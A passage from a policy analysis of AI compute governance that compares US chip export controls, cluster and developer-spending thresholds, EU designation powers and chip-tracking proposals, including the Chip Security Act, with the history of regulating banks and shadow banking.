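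Nvidia's sales fit Huang's argument. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Nvidia's latest annual report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had more than half of the country's AI chip market by July 2026, though Nvidia still led in frontier training.

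Huawei expanded. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Its rising market share alone doesn't prove growth, because that share would have risen when Nvidia left even if Huawei hadn't grown. The same limit applies to non-banks' share of mortgages.

The disagreement depends largely on whether Huawei lacks customers or components. If it lacks customers, American chip sales to China would take business from it and slow its growth. If it already sells every chip it can make, those sales would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output.

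In 2026, the shortage is in components, above all memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively puts the advanced capacity of Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's processors would need at most 20,000 of these under the firm's baseline forecast. Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 restrictions, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei gave half of them slower, more plentiful memory and designed them for prefill, where memory speed matters less. Like Nvidia, Huawei changed its design to get around a restriction, though Huawei's was a shortage of parts rather than a legal limit on the chip.

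For now, this favours Amodei's position. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Huang's argument may become stronger as Chinese memory production grows. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, up to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Customers would then matter more to Huawei's growth. They also help improve its software, because Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to find and fix the faults in Huawei's. Nvidia built much of its advantage by working with leading AI companies in this way.

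But selling more chips might not bring those customers back to Nvidia. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing blocked most imports. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks China may use H200s as a stopgap while its own production grows. Earlier American restrictions may have encouraged Beijing to take this position, but China had other reasons to want its own chips, and the evidence so far isn't enough to separate the two causes.

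### Evidence against the banking comparison

The November 2026 rule on rentals allows a fairer test of the banking comparison, because its effects are still to come. If the comparison is right, Chinese companies will replace part of the computing power they lose. They could rent below the threshold from several providers, smuggle more chips or buy more from Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects that tighter cloud rules could push demand towards buying hardware, including on grey markets. If large rentals fell sharply and none of the alternatives grew, that would count against the comparison, because few customers would have used the close substitutes available to them.

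Researchers could also copy the mortgage study that compared counties where banks were under more or less pressure. Until April 2025, export limits restricted training chips much more than chips for generating text. If the limits caused the switch to Chinese chips, companies should have switched faster for work where they could no longer buy good American chips, after allowing for how well Huawei's chips do each job. If they switched just as fast where American chips were still legal and better, that would suggest Beijing's industrial policy was the cause instead.

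Other lenders seldom replaced all the lending that banks gave up, so the comparison would fail in a different way if Chinese companies replaced all the computing power they lost to the limits. If they ended up with more than they would have had without the limits, the banking record would have been a poor guide to the size of the leakage, and Huang's warning would have been right.

The clearest contrary evidence on safety duties would be a leading developer training a much smaller model, or leaving the European market, mainly to avoid them. Either would mean that compliance costs far more than the comparison assumes.

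## Other ways to draw the line

Most of the avoidance described so far exploited rules that measured one or two properties of a chip. A government could instead combine more metrics, set limits for whole clusters, regulate large developers, regulate particular activities, or let an authority decide case by case. Regulators have tried a version of each in AI or in finance. Safeguards such as customer identity checks and chip tracking can make any of these rules harder to avoid.

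### Combining hardware measures

A rule with two measures can restrict chips that exceed both limits or chips that exceed either one. If a chip has to exceed both, the manufacturer can avoid the rule by lowering whichever measure is easier to lower, as Nvidia did in 2022 by slowing the links between chips. If exceeding either limit is enough, the manufacturer has to keep both measures within their limits. The January 2026 rule on sales to China takes this approach, with limits on speed and memory bandwidth.

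Combined measures can follow a chip's usefulness more closely. Ning and Wentzlaff's, for example, was a much better predictor than peak speed of how fast a chip runs a language model. If the 2023 rule had also limited memory bandwidth to 2,000 gigabytes per second, the H20 would have lost half its bandwidth and generated text for a single user about 40% more slowly than the H100 instead of faster.

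Each added limit also covers more ordinary products, and designers may find an approach that none of the limits covers, such as putting fast memory on the processor itself.

Before 2008, US banks faced limits on both their risk-weighted assets and their total assets, and they used conduits to avoid both. A second limit adds little protection if the same arrangement avoids it too.

### Limits on clusters

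The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110, now revoked, covered only clusters above 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. That threshold is high enough to exclude gamers, universities and most companies. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if operators wanted to deceive them.

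The order set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second without specifying the length of the numbers. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only about 7,100 B300s with 4-bit numbers. A threshold in TPP partly avoids this problem. At 16 bits, the order's threshold converts to a total TPP of 1.6 billion, which is 133 times the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule on rentals. The thresholds differ because the order was meant to inform the government about the very largest clusters, while the rental rule is supposed to keep Chinese companies from using even fairly small ones without a licence.

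Operators can get around a cluster threshold by splitting the cluster. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been exempt, even though an operator could use a method like DiLoCo to train one model across them. The rental rule's test for "linked" data centres may not cover that arrangement either.

Some researchers have proposed building the limit into the hardware so that chips could communicate quickly only within an approved group. Ansari considers this speculative and finds no published analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training without hindering scientific computing. One version would cap communication outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second. The groups that trained Covenant-72B each uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes, so that cap would not have affected their exchanges.

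Banking has no close counterpart to a cluster threshold, since a lender's loans don't have to be connected to each other.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. In their example, the rules would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative.

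They think compute thresholds miss too much. OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly took less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's failed bill SB 1047. Dozens of such small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model that the rule covers. Some risks also don't come from a model's properties. For example, a foreign government could steal a powerful algorithm from a careless developer, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

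Rules on companies also avoid some awkward definitions. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define when a model counts as new. A covered company could instead regularly report any new capabilities it has found. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, because such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for them.

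They compare AI developers to financial companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

California's SB 53, which became law a few months after Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, uses both a model test and a company test. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is a weaker test than spending in one respect, because a laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year and sells nothing would be above Ball and Ramakrishnan's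 spending threshold but exempt from California's heavier duties.

A developer could try to divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in several areas of law. They add that a sham division would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Genuinely small companies are a more serious problem. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, $500 million pays for about 7 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. Those prices are optimistic and developers have many other expenses, but a company could probably stay below $1 billion and still train a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate those developers.

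### Why a spending test differs from a bank licence

Lending moved away from banks, the type of company that governments regulated most strictly, but that doesn't necessarily make finance a poor model for AI rules. "Bank" is a legal category, and a test of size or spending works differently.

A finance company can make the same mortgage as a bank without a banking licence, so lending could move outside the category of banks without changing much. Research spending is more closely tied to frontier development. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research can change its name, owners or legal form and still be above a $1 billion threshold. To get below it, the company would have to give up nine-tenths of its research. V, the value lost by switching in the switching condition from the banking section, is therefore far larger here than for bank lending.

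The test is less reliable near the threshold, where a company that spends $1.1 billion could escape it with modest cuts. Companies also lobby to raise such thresholds. After the 2008 crisis, US banking groups with assets of $50 billion or more automatically came under stricter supervision. Mid-sized banks campaigned against this, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, avoided some of the stricter rules as a result. It failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

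A size test also can't keep a company's customers from leaving. In banking, activity escaped regulation mostly because borrowers and savers went elsewhere or banks sold their loans. Few banks gave up their licences. AI users could likewise turn to smaller developers if regulation made the large developers' products more expensive or less useful. Cost alone probably won't drive many users away, since duties that cost $10 million a year are only 0.1% of sales for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A duty to refuse certain requests might drive away more.

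### Rules for activities

A rule can also apply to an activity, whoever carries it out. Thresholds on training runs already work this way. In finance, this is called the functional approach, and Chiu's *Transcending Regulatory Fragmentation and the Construction of an Economy-Society Discourse* examines its use in shadow banking. Regulators usually sort companies into banks, insurers and investment firms, but different types of company can perform the same function. Banks do much of what people call shadow banking. A repo, for example, gives a bank short-term funding much as a deposit does, and Chiu cites research finding that EU banks got at least 79% of their short-term funding from repos.

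Chiu thinks the functional approach is good at finding such markets but doubts that regulators should automatically apply the same rules to similar functions. Rules written for deposits, for example, may not prevent the forced sales that can spread through the repo market. Chiu also questions whether the approach overcomes legal arbitrage, as it is meant to. A functional rule still needs a legal definition, and companies can design products that fall just outside it. Chiu would use the approach mainly to monitor markets and leave the choice of rules to public debate.

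AI rules based on function have similar trouble with definitions. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and healthcare, or in small choices that contribute to those decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business might therefore have had to write both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They add that users can't detect or fix a flaw that arose during training, such as a tendency to deceive.

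The rental rule's exemption for recommender systems is narrower, but somebody still has to check what the chips are doing. Software can partly do this without reading the customer's data. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work. That accuracy may also be too low when training runs are rare. If a provider has 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training runs, and the classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

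### Designation by an authority

The AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider before it designates a model below the training threshold, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

This power can cover a small model that is unusually capable because it learned from a larger one or reasons at length. It also gives developers no fixed number to stay below. But companies can't easily predict whether they will be covered, and the authority needs enough staff and information to find the right models.

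US financial regulators have had a similar power since 2010. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company other than a bank as systemically important and place it under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2013 and 2014, it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital.

MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. GE Capital sold more than half its assets, and the council released it the same year. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated. GE Capital's case is the most encouraging for supporters of designation, because the company won its release by becoming smaller and less risky. However, other lenders bought many of its loans, so part of the risk moved to them.

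Designation may be even harder for the EU, because its power applies to individual models, while the American power applies to companies. MetLife's designation took more than a year, and the court case took longer. Developers often replace their models within months, so they could easily replace a model before an inquiry into it ends. Designation is therefore probably more useful for making occasional exceptions to a threshold than for replacing one.

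### Affiliates, avoidance and revision

Any size threshold needs a rule for counting related companies together. SB 53 adds up the revenue of companies under common control. The rental rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

A test based only on ownership can miss other connections between companies. Banks generally didn't own their conduits but were tied to them by guarantees. A large AI developer could similarly pay an independent company to train a model, supply the company with chips or synthetic data, and license the result. A better test would also cover who paid for the training and who controls the model.

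A law can also forbid arrangements whose purpose is to avoid it. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount, and in 1986 Congress made doing so a crime. A compute rule could likewise count several rentals or training runs as one if the customer divided them to avoid a threshold. Purpose can be hard to prove, though, and a vague clause leaves honest companies unsure what they may do. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rental rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tougher chip licensing.

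Thresholds also need revision. SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but legislators still have to act on them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, though Ansari notes that the act contains no formula for automatic adjustment. A formula avoids delay but can raise the threshold too quickly. If a law raised a threshold of 10^26 operations fivefold each year, it would reach 1.25 × 10^28 after three years, a 125-fold increase. If the largest training runs grew only threefold a year, they would be 27 times larger, and the threshold might cover no models at all.

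### Checking customers and tracking chips

Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring computing hardware or enforcing rules on it. "Currently deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
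| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Needs many inspectors |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Can't distinguish training from other heavy computing |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can use several providers |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Owners may not report resales |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Special equipment might fake a location |
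| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Identity checks for cloud customers resemble those at banks. One proposal would also have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If providers sent a warning at 3.5 million, a customer who split the run equally among four providers would use 1.75 million at each and trigger no warning. Providers or a regulator would have to combine the records to detect the full run.

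A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023, so starting the records would be fairly easy. Keeping them accurate would require inspecting some of the chips. Suppose a data centre registers 5,000 chips and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 randomly chosen chips has a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

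Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded message that only the chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. The chip's greatest possible distance is

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because ordinary networks cause delays too. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the policy research institute IAPS, recommends combining such checks with a central registry.

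Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews one of the CSET researchers who compared ways of checking where chips are. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, video inspections and owners' inventory software were not secure enough. In the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. They still see inspections as a useful follow-up because timed signals have serious limitations, such as a smuggler's ability to keep a chip offline, although a chip that stops replying at least gives investigators a lead.

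A regulator also needs to know more than a chip's location. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would therefore help against smuggling but not against unlicensed rentals, where the violation depends on who the customer is.

Counting operations on the chip would provide the missing information about use, but it is much further off. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly until somebody authorised renews it. H100s already contain counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's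 owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If work began in early 2027, the system would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Many countries would also object to chips that a foreign government could switch off.

### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported advanced chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The department could choose among several methods, including timed signals and periodic inspections.

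The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. By July, senators expected to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. It was still under negotiation in mid-November. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the final text of the defence bill should appear in December.

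The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association but has apparently been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, the company had announced software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

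CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the measure to the defence bill has prevented proper debate. Rehman supports the bill's aim but thinks the bill is too weak, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The registry calculation above also works only if the missing chips are not brought back for the day of the visit. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a system would check for the licence before a chip could connect.

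### Comparing the options

The table scores each option on the five tests from the first section. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they assume the law counts affiliates together. They also depend on the aim, since rules for developers can't deny anything to a foreign company that never enters the regulator's market, even if those rules score well.

| Option | Tracks the target | Outsiders can verify it | Costly to escape | Stays valid | Spares others | Best suited to |
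|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed alone | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Denial |
| Several hardware measures | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Denial |
| Cluster threshold | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Reporting, or limiting rentals |
| Spending by developers | Fair | Good | Good, except near the line | Fair | Good | Supervision |
| Activity or use | Good if the definition works | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Monitoring |
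| Designation | Good | Fair | Good | Good if the authority keeps up | Good | Exceptions to another rule |
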